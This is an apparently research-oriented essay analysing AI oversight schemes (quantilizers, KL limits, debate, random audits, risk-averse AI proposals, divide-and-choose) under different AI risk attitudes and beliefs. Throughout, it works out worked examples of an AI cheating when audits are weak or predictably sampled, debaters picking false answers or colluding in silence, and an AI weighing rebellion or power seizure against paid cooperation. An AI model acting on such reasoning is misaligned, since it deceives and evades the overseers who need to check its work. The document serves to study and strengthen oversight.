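LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Language models make a basic version easy to build, though, because a program can sample answers from them. The program draws N answers, ranks them with a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and picks one of the top m at random. An answer that the language model gives with probability B appears NB times on average among the N samples, and each copy has at most a 1/m chance of being picked. The program therefore returns that answer with probability at most (N/m)B, which is the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = m/N.

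Setting m to 1 gives *best-of-N* sampling, a common method in which the program always returns the top answer. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Small values of q take a lot of computation, since a q of one in a million would require at least a million samples per answer.

Recent research on best-of-N has focused on getting good answers from an imperfect reward model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures success by how often the selected answer beats one from the base model. If the ranking were perfect and there were no ties, best-of-100 would win 99% of the time. An exact quantilizer with q = 0.01 would win 99.5% of the time with the same cost bound, which is consistent with the optimality theorem.

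*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses reward hacking, in which a high-scoring answer exploits errors in the reward model. Earlier work kept the distribution of selected answers close to the base model's. This paper instead lowers an answer's score when the reward model's estimate is uncertain, and tests the method on mathematics and reasoning problems. The penalty makes the selection itself more pessimistic, whereas a quantilizer does not select pessimistically. A quantilizer's cost bound holds however the answers are ranked, so designers can rank them by the penalized score without losing the bound.

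Some methods select pieces of an answer as the model writes it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) tests a block-by-block version of best-of-N that scores partial answers with a learned value function. This brings back the problem with repeated decisions. Picking the best of four complete answers makes no answer more than four times as likely. Picking the best of four candidates for each of ten blocks generates about the same amount of text, but it can make an answer up to 4^10, or about a million, times as likely.

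### Limits on divergence from a base model

Developers also train language models to earn more reward while staying close to a base model. They usually measure closeness with the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of an output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base model, averaged over the new policy's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

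A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is log(1/q), which is 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. But another policy with the same divergence doesn't necessarily have a quantilizer's cost bound, because its divergence can come from making one kind of output much more likely. A disaster with a base probability of one in a million could reach a probability of about 38% under such a policy, compared with 0.01% under the quantilizer. A limit on average divergence therefore protects much less against rare disasters than a limit on how much more likely each action can become.

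Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a related weakness when errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. A policy can then give a tiny probability to outputs with enormous errors and otherwise behave like the base model. Its average reward can be arbitrarily high and its KL divergence from the base model close to zero, even though it is no more useful than the base model.

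Kwa and colleagues also studied a rule that samples from outputs whose reward is above a threshold. This is a quantilizer with q equal to the share of outputs above the threshold. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, raising the threshold far enough brings average true quality back down to that of the base distribution. A very small q can therefore remove the benefit of quantilizing as well as weaken the cost bound. If the errors are independent and have sufficiently light tails, average true quality can keep rising. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the models' scores mostly looked light-tailed, but they warn that future reward sources may differ.

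A different problem arises if the base model only imitates the people the designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a careful imitator can't rule out everything those people would never do, especially in unfamiliar situations. Suppose they would never take some harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then take it 1% of the time, which satisfies the bound relative to the imitator but not relative to the people.

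Cohen and colleagues tested KL limits with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With a total KL limit of 20 nats per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent partly learned the same behavior. A second language model judged the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

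The agent used most of its divergence allowance to switch to silence, and staying silent then added little divergence. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the total allowance, silence was at least as frequent. They conclude that developers should limit the total divergence over a conversation, not the average per token. A divergence of ten nats corresponds to a quantilizer with a q of about one in 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 of the training conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence.

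Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers every model of the trusted people that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If one of the models is correct, which is highly probable, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the people do. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. A quantilizer based on this imitator would keep its 1/q bound relative to the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues don't know a practical way to compute such an imitator. Consensus sampling, which compares several existing models, also declines to answer when the models agree too little.

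## What changes if the AI likes risk?

A quantilizer's cost bound holds for every utility function, so it still holds if the AI likes risk. Debate and random opening leave more of the choice to the AI, so its attitude to risk can matter there, though not in a game with only two outcomes.

### Winning or losing

Suppose a debate ends in a win or a loss, and the AI cares about nothing else. If a strategy wins with probability p, its expected utility is

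p × u(win) + (1 − p) × u(loss) = u(loss) + p × [u(win) − u(loss)].

The term in brackets is positive if the AI prefers winning, so expected utility rises with p. Every expected-utility maximizer with that preference therefore picks the strategy most likely to win. Its attitude to risk doesn't change this choice, because risk attitudes affect how an agent values intermediate outcomes compared with the extremes, and this game has no intermediate outcomes.

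The economists Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf used this fact in bargaining experiments in 1979. Their subjects divided lottery tickets instead of money, and each ticket raised its holder's chance of winning a fixed prize. Roth and Malouf could then test bargaining theories without first measuring how much each subject liked risk. The same fact holds for agents that overweight or underweight probabilities, as long as they always prefer a higher chance of winning.

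A strict maximin player judges each strategy only by its worst possible outcome. If every strategy might lose, it has no preference between a 99% chance of winning and a 1% chance. When human judgments vary, honest play in doubly-efficient debate wins at least 60% of the time but can still lose, so a strict maximin debater has no reason to choose it. A maximin player in von Neumann's sense does have a reason, because it averages over chance outcomes.

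If the AI cares about its total wins over several debates, middling outcomes, such as winning one debate of two, are possible again. Suppose honesty gives the AI an independent 50% chance of winning each of two debates. A rhetorical trick has a 45% chance of working on this judge. If it works, the AI wins both debates, and otherwise the AI loses both. Honesty averages 1 win and the trick averages 0.9. But if the AI's utility is the square of its wins, honesty has an expected utility of 1.5 and the trick 1.8, so the AI uses the trick.

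### Graded scores

In prover-estimator debate, the prover earns points for spotting errors in the estimator's probabilities. The theorem limits a dishonest prover's average score, but a risk-seeking prover may accept a low average for a chance of a high score.

In the earlier example with four sub-claims, the prover's bet gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four. Suppose the prover's utility is e^x, where x is its score. This function makes the prover risk-seeking and also works for negative scores. The prover then values the bet as much as a sure gain of 0.078. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average that can be as low as 1/256, or about 0.004. The risk-seeking prover would therefore choose the lie over a sure 0.004, even though the lie gains nothing on average.

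The theorem's limit also averages over questions, so it allows a prover to win heavily with some lies if it loses enough on others.

Risk aversion can cause problems too, because an honest prover's score also varies. If that score were as spread out as the bet above, a prover with the risk-averse utility −e^(−x) would prefer it to a sure zero only if it averaged at least 0.11.

A game that is zero-sum in points may not be zero-sum in utility. Two risk-seekers would both rather toss a coin for one point than take a certain draw, so they share an interest in raising the stakes. Von Neumann's theorem no longer applies to their game, and a risk-seeking estimator has less reason to hold down the prover's average. The scoring rule that Kovařík and Carey studied has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, a risk-neutral debater exaggerated if it thought its chance of success was above 50%. For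 a debater with utility e^x, the threshold is 44%.

The designers can fix this with Roth and Malouf's method. If scores run from −1 to 1, a score of s becomes a (1 + s)/2 chance of winning a single prize. A prover that averages zero then wins the prize half the time, and one that averages 1/256 wins it about 50.2% of the time, so a prover that cares only about the prize prefers the higher average whatever its attitude to risk. The drawback is that the training signal is noisier, and it would take about 260,000 debates for a difference that small to reach two standard errors.

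### When larger penalties don't deter

Random opening deters cheating only if the AI minds the penalty enough. Suppose the overseer has a 10% chance of catching a cheat, undetected cheating is worth 1, the penalty is 20, and honesty is worth 0. Cheating averages 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so a risk-neutral AI is honest. For an AI with utility e^x, honesty is worth e^0 = 1 and cheating is worth

0.9 × e^1 + 0.1 × e^(−20) ≈ 2.45,

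so it cheats. A larger penalty would not help. The second term is already almost zero and can't fall below it, and the first term alone is greater than 1.

The table shows what it takes to deter AIs with different decision rules when undetected cheating is worth 1.

| Decision rule | Penalty needed if the detection chance is 10% | Detection chance needed if the penalty is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict maximin | Any | Any |
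| Risk-averse, utility −e^(−x) | 1.9 | 1 in 770 million |
| Risk-neutral | 9 | 4.8% |
| Mildly risk-seeking, utility e^(0.1x) | 29 | 10.8% |
| Strongly risk-seeking, utility e^x | No penalty is enough | 63% |

The mild risk-seeker would be hard to spot in a test with small stakes. It values a coin toss between 0 and 1 at 0.51, and a risk-neutral AI values it at 0.5. Yet the mild risk-seeker cheats in the example, where a risk-neutral AI does not.

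An overseer who suspects that the AI strongly favors risk has to use something other than the penalty: she could open 64 items in every 100, or cut the AI's gain when it cheats undetected from 1 to about 0.1.

With a penalty of 20, the risk-averse AI in the table is nearly as cautious as a maximin player. With a penalty of 1, it cheats unless the chance of detection is above 27%, while a maximin player is honest at any chance above zero. Evidence that an AI dislikes risk is therefore far from enough to support a safety argument that relies on maximin play.

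### How language models treat gambles

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 language models and kept the 29 that were competent and consistent enough to score. In one test, a user asks whether to take a sure payment or a gamble. The researchers varied the sure payment to find the amount at which each model's advice switched.

When the gamble's prize was $10, most models treated the question as a math problem and recommended whichever option had the higher average payout. When prizes ranged from $1,000 to $1 billion, all 29 models were risk-averse. On average, they switched to recommending the sure payment when it was 32% below the gamble's average value. This discount ranged from 5% for Grok 4.3 to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A maximin adviser would accept almost any sure payment over a gamble that might pay nothing, so its discount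 would be close to 100%, far above that of any model.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) found similar results with a different task. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, they had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its average return and its standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. All twelve were risk-averse, but the most averse model was nearly four times as averse as the least. The fitted estimates imply that the least averse model would prefer an average return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30% to an average return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and that the most averse would choose the opposite. The models ranked portfolios consistently, but adding a clearly worse third option often changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two.

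The evidence is mixed on whether a model's attitude to risk carries over between settings. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three simulated tasks: steering a drone in wind, deciding how urgently patients need care, and investing. Participants rated the danger and chose what to do, which helps distinguish an AI that misjudges a risk from one that accepts it. Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models also varied less than the people did.

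Fish and colleagues found less agreement between types of test. A model's answers to a questionnaire about activities such as skydiving predicted how risky its advice was on personal dilemmas such as changing careers, but its choices on lotteries didn't. Most Claude models were fairly tolerant of risk on the questionnaire but fairly averse to it on the lotteries.

These studies are evidence against assuming that current models play maximin. They are weaker evidence about whether a model would risk a penalty to cheat, because most of the choices were hypothetical or concerned a user's money. An overseer would need to test the model's behavior with the rewards and penalties she plans to use.

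### How prompts and training shift the attitude

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. With a neutral prompt, all six scored in the average range. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 22.7 with the neutral prompt, 44.6 with a prompt that encouraged boldness, and 15.9 with a prompt that encouraged caution. The result of testing an AI's risk attitude may therefore not hold after someone rewrites its instructions.

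Wang and colleagues also tried to predict the models' choices between lotteries from standard utility functions. The best function predicted 94% of choices for a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, up from 70% before that training. For a version trained to imitate a reasoning model, it predicted only 60%, not far above guessing. "Risk-averse" or "risk-seeking" may not usefully describe such a model. Further training on choices generated from a target utility function shifted the models' risk attitudes more reliably than prompting did.

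Training can set a model's attitude to risk fairly precisely. Buchanan and Foster trained one version of Llama toward two attitudes, nearly risk-neutral and clearly risk-averse, and its later choices closely matched both.

Some methods instead train a model to do better in bad cases. They often use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average result in a chosen worst fraction of cases. At 100%, this is the ordinary average, and as the fraction shrinks toward zero, it approaches the worst case. In the checking example with a penalty of 1 and a 10% chance of detection, an AI that considers only the worst half of outcomes values cheating at 0.6 and cheats. It would be honest only if it considered less than the worst 20%.

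*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied this idea to training with human feedback. The resulting models earned a higher average reward than the alternatives on the prompts where models usually did worst. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model whose level of risk aversion users can set when they run it. These results don't show how such models would respond to random checks, because giving fewer bad answers to difficult prompts is different from avoiding gambles.

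### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors behavior with a high average reward. Some methods have the model attempt a task several times and give credit for the best attempt, which can favor behavior whose rewards vary more.

Suppose a careful approach always scores 0.6, while a bold one scores 1 with probability 30% and 0 otherwise. With one attempt, the careful approach is twice as good on average. With four independent attempts, the best careful score is still 0.6, but the best bold score averages

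1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 0.76.

Training on the best of four would therefore teach the model to be bold.

The effect on penalties is larger. In the example with a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of 20, the overseer catches all four cheating attempts only once in 10,000, so the best of the four averages about 0.998, while honesty scores 0. For honesty to score higher, she would need at least a 47% chance of catching each attempt, compared with 4.8% under ordinary training.

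If each attempt either passes or fails, independently of the others, then raising each attempt's chance of passing also raises the chance that at least one passes. The best-of-four rule then favors the same approach as ordinary training, as in a win-or-lose debate. It can still favor attempts that differ, because they are less likely to fail together.

A model trained this way may gamble without liking risk in general. The designers can avoid the problem with cheating by subtracting the penalty for every attempt the overseer catches, even if another attempt scored better.

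### A proposal to make AIs risk-averse

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that developers should try to make AIs risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, as a safeguard in case an AI turns out to have goals its developers didn't want. Such an AI could try to seize power, or it could cooperate in return for payment. If it cares only about its average resources and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning control of the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate, whereas a risk-averse AI might accept a small payment.

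They recommend *constant absolute risk aversion*, which means that an agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much it already has. The utility of wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a higher α means more risk aversion. Their main example has w in dollars and α = 0.01. Since utility can't exceed 1, a successful rebellion is worth at most 1 however much it wins. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. The AI also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars. It cooperates if

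0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires about $394. Spread over time at a 10% annual discount rate, that is a wage of about ten cents a day. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the payment rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be less than a highly capable AI's work is worth.

Thornley and MacAskill argue that audits and debates would also work better on a risk-averse AI. Suppose honest work pays it $394 for certain, sabotage that an audit detects leaves it with nothing, and undetected sabotage brings unlimited wealth. If nothing is worth 0 to the AI and unlimited wealth is worth 1, honesty is worth 0.98 and sabotage is worth at most the chance of escaping the audit. A 2% chance of detection is therefore enough to deter sabotage. If honest work pays $800, a chance of about one in 3,000 is enough. Increasing the prize for sabotage eventually stops mattering to this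 AI, just as increasing the penalty eventually stops mattering to a risk-loving AI with utility e^x.

Too much risk aversion could also keep the AI from cooperating. Given a choice between a 51% chance of $394 for cooperating and a 99% chance of getting $10 by stealing, the AI in the example cooperates. If its risk aversion, α, were above about 0.07, it would steal. A strict maximin AI would have no reason to prefer cooperation to rebellion, because either could leave it with nothing. The proposal therefore needs the AI to be moderately risk-averse, far short of maximin.

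### Objections to the proposal

The plan works only if the AI thinks payment for cooperating is more likely than success in rebelling. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful AI might be too confident of success for the plan to work. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems. Those systems could reveal their real goals and help with safety research.

A weaker AI that seeks risk may rebel early, when it is likely to fail, and so give people a clear warning. A cautious one may wait, taking payments to cooperate until a rebellion is safer. But relying on early attempts means accepting some chance that one succeeds, and paying a cautious AI to cooperate could produce useful work as well as evidence of bad goals.

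An AI might also reason that it should abandon these preferences, since choosing a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe looks foolish. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit the AI through a series of trades. Many risk-averse agents would accept a long run of favorable gambles even if they would reject each one alone, because the luck tends to even out. But an agent with constant absolute risk aversion that rejects each independent gamble also rejects the whole series, so repetition gives it no reason to change its preferences.

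Another objection is that a cautious AI could refuse useful instructions that slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe. Paying the AI helps if it could use the money to soften the catastrophe. If it thinks it has a 90% chance of receiving and spending the payment even in a catastrophe, it will obey an instruction that makes a catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. It would need to be 99.9% sure to obey an instruction that makes a catastrophe 1,000 times as likely. For this reason, Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining strong risk aversion with an unrestricted goal of maximizing welfare.

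The most difficult objection concerns training. Developers can offer an AI small gambles, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. An AI that already wants vast resources and understands its situation could also pretend to be cautious until it gets that chance. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge both problems, but think risk aversion may be simple enough for an AI to learn before it becomes able to pretend.

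### Does caution at low stakes carry over?

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to make risk-averse choices when prizes were at most $100. They then asked it to choose between a safe option called "Cooperate" and riskier ones when the prizes were astronomically large.

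| Training method | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked examples | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

Caution learned at low stakes therefore partly carried over to stakes 98 orders of magnitude higher. The effect also appeared in other sizes of Qwen and in Gemma and Llama models. But even the best versions failed to choose the safe option about 30% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that this is too unreliable for a safeguard.

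In a follow-up, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach caution as part of a model's character. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained four Qwen and Gemma models to behave as if such a description were always in their instructions. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than rules for particular situations. Adding worked examples to the description usually made the results worse.

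The character training didn't use the test's format, a menu of options with numerical probabilities. The researchers then changed that format, for instance by replacing the numbers with words or having the model act through a software tool. Averaged over four such changes, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. But on the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

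The training also had side effects. One Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which could interfere with Thornley and MacAskill's plan to delay payment for work that people can't yet evaluate. At a 10% annual discount rate, a five-year delay raises the necessary payment from $394 to about $633, and a less patient AI would require more.

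Neither experiment gave a model a real opportunity to rebel or tested a model that was hiding its goals. The experiments show that training can change how models answer questions about large gambles, which is necessary but far from sufficient for the proposal to work.

### Agents designed to assume the worst

Instead of training an AI to dislike risk, designers could build one that evaluates its options by the worst case. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule of this kind in 1989, called *maxmin expected utility*. An agent that can't settle on one set of probabilities considers every probability distribution P in a set C and chooses the action a that achieves

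max over a of (min over P in C of the expected utility of a under P).

Most cases fall between ordinary expected utility, where C contains only one distribution, and strict maximin, where C contains every possible distribution.

Suppose undetected cheating is worth 1, the penalty is 5, and the AI thinks the chance of detection is somewhere between 5% and 20%. An expected-value maximizer that uses the midpoint, 12.5%, values cheating at 0.25 and cheats. A maxmin agent uses the least favorable figure, 20%, which makes cheating worth −0.2, so it is honest.

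An agent can be pessimistic about unknown probabilities and still like risk. For example, if a maxmin agent has utility e^x and the highest chance of detection it considers possible is 20%, it values cheating at about 2.2 and honesty at 1, so it cheats.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter applied a similar rule to reinforcement learning in 2020. Their agent keeps a set of plausible models of the world and follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. A more pessimistic agent keeps more models in the set. Pessimism discourages the agent from experimenting, so it can ask a mentor to act in its place. Under certain assumptions, they proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. They also proved that it eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while asking for help less and less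 often. The agent is idealized, and running it exactly would take far too much computing power.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing in 2020, addresses worlds too complex for an agent to model in full. A hypothesis may describe only part of the world. For instance, it may specify that every second number in a sequence is zero and leave the other numbers open. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case the hypothesis allows. The theory also has a rule for updating these partial hypotheses that keeps the agent's plans consistent as it learns.

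These agents guard against bad results by their own measure, which may not include harm to people. Their caution can also fade as they learn. An agent like Cohen and Hutter's may be honest while it considers a strict overseer plausible. If it then sees its overseer open only one item in 100 for a thousand batches, it drops the strict overseer from its set of plausible models and may start to cheat, whereas a strict maximin player would stay honest.

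## What changes if the AI acts on beliefs about others?

If an AI starts to cheat because it has seen its overseer open very few items, it is acting on a belief about her. A maximin player would ignore that evidence, but a player that chooses a best response relies on it. Such a player can earn more than its security level if its beliefs are right and less if they are wrong. Its behavior can also change when its beliefs do, even if the rules and payoffs stay the same.

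### Cutting a cake for a particular chooser

Suppose all the chocolate on a cake lies in one fifth of it, and the divider cares only about size. A maximin divider cuts the cake into equal halves and gets 0.5 of the cake. If the divider believes that the chooser cares only about chocolate, it can cut a piece that is about 0.1 of the cake but has slightly more than half the chocolate. The chooser takes that piece, and the divider keeps about 0.9.

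If the belief is wrong and the chooser also cares only about size, she takes the large piece and leaves the divider about 0.1. A divider that gives its belief a probability of p averages

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p),

which is more than 0.5 when p is above 50%. A risk-neutral divider should therefore gamble whenever it is more than 50% confident. A risk-seeker with utility x² would gamble above 30%. The divider could also use its belief but limit how far it can fall below its security level. If it will accept a loss of at most 0.1, it can put slightly more than half the chocolate in a piece with 0.4 of the cake, and so get either 0.6 or 0.4.

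The chooser still gets at least half by her own measure. If she loves chocolate, she gets just over half of the chocolate, and if she cares about size, she gets 0.9 of the cake. But a divider that knows her tastes can keep her share close to half, while one that ignores them may leave her a piece she values much more.

The chooser's guarantee of half the total value assumes that a piece is worth the sum of its parts to her. *Guarantees in Fair Division* (2019) also covers preferences for which this isn't true. In general, the chooser is guaranteed only the value of her better piece under the division that is worst for her. Suppose the goods include a pair of gloves, and she has no use for a single glove. A divider that knows this and can sell single gloves can put one in each pile. It then keeps a glove without having to make the other pile more attractive to her.

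### Dividing when tastes are uncertain

A divider rarely knows the chooser's tastes exactly. In *Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2022) study a divider that knows only how likely the chooser is to have each of various tastes. Each player values a pile at the sum of the values of the goods in it, and the divider can split any good between the piles.

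If the divider knew the chooser's values, it would rank the goods by the ratio of its own value to hers. It would keep the goods with the highest ratios and leave just enough in the other pile to make her choose it. It would need to split at most one good.

A divider that is unsure what the chooser values has a reason to split several goods between the piles. In one of Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's examples, the divider prefers a cake's filling and suspects that the chooser values the icing and the cherry. The pile it wants could contain all the filling, 59% of the icing and 31% of the cherry. Leaving some icing and some cherry in the other pile makes the chooser's preference between the piles less variable, which lowers the chance that she takes the one the divider wants. A risk-averse divider should spread the goods even more.

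A divider can guarantee itself exactly half by splitting every good equally, so the best division under its beliefs gives it at least half on average. For a broad class of beliefs, it can expect more than half only if it thinks the chooser's relative values differ from its own. If it expects her to value the goods in the same proportions as it does, an equal split is optimal, and the maximin prediction holds even though the divider isn't playing for the worst case.

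The advantage depends on the number of goods. In the table, each player's value for each good is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Each share is an average payoff divided by the average value of all the goods.

| | Divider's share | Chooser's share |
|---|---|---|
| Two goods | 53% | 76% |
| Very many goods | 75% | 50% |

With two goods, the divider can't predict the chooser's choice well and has to offer her a good deal. With many goods, her unusual tastes tend to cancel out, so she will almost certainly take whichever pile has slightly more in it. With 100 goods, the divider puts its favorite 45 or so in one pile and the rest in the other, and the chooser takes the favorites only 4% of the time. By its own measure, the divider gets about 70% of the total value when she leaves it the favorites and about 30% when she takes them.

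An AI that sorts 100 budget items into two packages could gain in the same way. The overseer would get a package she values at about half the total, and the AI would nearly always get the items it valued most. The AI wouldn't need to know how much she values any particular item.

### From beliefs to maximin

Business partners use a version of divide-and-choose called the Texas Shoot-Out to end a joint venture. One partner names a price, and the other must either buy the first partner's half or sell her own at that price. *The Texas Shoot-Out under Knightian Uncertainty* (Bauch and Riedel, 2022) compares how a maximin divider and one with beliefs would set the price.

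Suppose the company is worth x to the partner who names the price. If he names x/2, he ends up with x/2 whether he buys or sells, so this is his maximin price. Now suppose he believes that its value to the other partner is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that she will choose whichever option is better for her. If he names a price p up to 1/2, she sells when her value is below 2p. His average payoff is therefore

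2p(x − p) + (1 − 2p)p,

which is highest at p = x/4 + 1/8.

If the company is worth x = 0.2 to the partner who sets the price, his maximin price is 0.1 and his price based on beliefs is 0.175. The higher price earns him 0.1225 on average instead of a certain 0.1, because the other partner will probably buy. If she sells, he pays 0.175 and gains only 0.025. The higher price can also leave the company with the partner who values it less. For example, if it is worth 0.3 to her, she still prefers to sell at 0.175. With the maximin price, the partner who values the company more always gets it.

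Bauch and Riedel also consider a divider who isn't sure of the probabilities and applies maxmin expected utility to a range of plausible distributions. If his own value is near the middle of what he expects hers to be, he names a price of half his value. If his value is very low or very high, he still sets a strategic price. As the range of distributions widens, he names half at values further from the middle, until he names half, the maximin price, whatever his value is.

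An AI that acts on its beliefs about its overseer could divide fairly while it knows little about the overseer and less fairly as it learns more. An equal division early on would be poor evidence about its later behavior.

### Predicting which items the overseer opens

The AI's beliefs about the overseer also matter when she opens items at random, because her sample may be less random than she thinks. Suppose she opens 20 of 100 items, and the AI gains 1 from undetected cheating and loses 5 when caught. Cheating is worthwhile only on items with less than about a 17% chance of being opened, so the AI has no reason to cheat if every item has the same 20% chance.

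But suppose she tends to start near the top of the list, so that 16 of the 20 items she opens are among the first 40. Each of the last 60 then has only a 4 in 60 chance of inspection, or about 7%. An AI that has noticed the pattern can put one bad item there, for an average payoff of 0.93 − 0.33 = 0.6. Choosing the 20 items at random would deter it.

### Choosing the side that will win

A debater that acts on beliefs about the judge may prefer a false answer that she is likely to accept. For example, an AI might choose between a true answer and a popular false one, where its chance of winning depends on whether the judge already leans towards the false one. If the AI believes she does, it may give the false answer.

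| | Judge has no prior view | Judge leans towards the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives the true answer | 90% | 60% |
| AI gives the false answer | 20% | 80% |

The true answer wins at least 60% of the time and the false one may win as little as 20% of the time, so a debater that maximizes its worst-case chance of winning tells the truth. A debater that maximizes its chance of winning given its beliefs about the judge lies if it is more than 78% sure that the judge leans towards the false answer.

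*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models choose which side of a debate to defend. The researchers gave o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. Before a debate, a model read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own answer, and then picked a side. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge, even when they would face no opponent.

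The judge described to the debaters was fictional, and a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates under instructions to be objective. The debaters persuaded it more often when they defended their own earlier answers, so they probably lost some debates by choosing the side that suited the fictional judge. However, when another model compared the arguments, it gave higher marks to those that went against a debater's own answer. Since the questions had no agreed answers, Carro and colleagues couldn't measure whether debaters would defend a factual error to please a judge.

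Beliefs about the opponent can have the same effect. Irving and colleagues proposed self-play, in which each debater's own abilities are good evidence of its opponent's. A debater that can't find the flaw in its own false argument could therefore take this as a sign that the argument is safe to use.

### Why the payoffs must be strictly zero-sum

A debater may also expect its opponent to hold back. Whether it should hold back too depends on whether both can gain by doing so, and in a strictly zero-sum debate they can't. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the two payoffs always add up to 1, so their averages also add up to 1 under any plan, including a randomized one. A plan that gives one debater more than it would get by competing therefore gives the other less, and the other does better to compete.

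Rules that would improve an ordinary discussion can remove this protection. Suppose that, to keep debates clear, the designers make both debaters lose if the judge is confused. One debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's plan, but the flaw is hard to explain. If it says nothing, it has a 50% chance of winning. If it explains the flaw, there is a 10% chance that the judge gets confused, and otherwise its chance of winning rises to 55%.

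| | Says nothing | Explains the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion counts as a draw, worth 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.545 |
| Confusion counts as a loss for both | 0.5 | 0.495 |

The debater exposes the flaw under the zero-sum rule and stays silent under the other rule. The same problem arises if both debaters get the full reward whenever the judge likes both answers. A debater that criticizes its opponent then risks losing its reward of 1 and can't get more than 1 by winning.

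A zero-sum score isn't enough if the debaters care about anything besides the score. Suppose both want the judge to accept a certain false answer, and each values this at w. If one debater gives that answer and the other can refute it, refuting it earns a win worth 1 but gives up w, so the opponent refutes it as long as w is below 1. A small shared interest does no harm here because the same answer also decides who wins.

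A small interest does matter if both debaters give the same false answer, or propose plans with the same flaw. If the judge only compares the two plans, reporting a shared flaw leaves each debater's chance of winning at 50%, so any positive w is enough to keep both silent. The judge can restore the incentive by awarding the win to whichever debater reports the flaw, which fits Irving and colleagues' rule that the more informative debater should win.

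Different beliefs can create a joint gain even if the debaters' goals are exactly opposed. Suppose one debater thinks a certain argument has a 70% chance of persuading the judge, and its opponent thinks the chance is 40%. If this argument decides the debate, the first expects a 70% chance of winning and the opponent expects a 60% chance. Both would then be glad to focus on this argument and leave other flaws aside. Only one of them can be right about the odds, but either way the judge doesn't hear their criticism of those flaws.

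Training may also leave the debaters with goals that aren't quite opposed. During training, the judge's approval and the higher recorded score always go to the same debater, so one debater could come to value the approval and the other the score. If the judge ever approved of the first debater but the second got the higher score, both could count the outcome as a win.

One reply is that every method of oversight shares this weakness. An AI that cares about something other than its assigned reward is a problem even when it is the only AI being overseen, and designers shouldn't count on a second AI to contain it. It is fair to treat that problem separately, but the safety argument for debate then also needs an argument about what the debaters want, which a zero-sum scoring rule can't provide.

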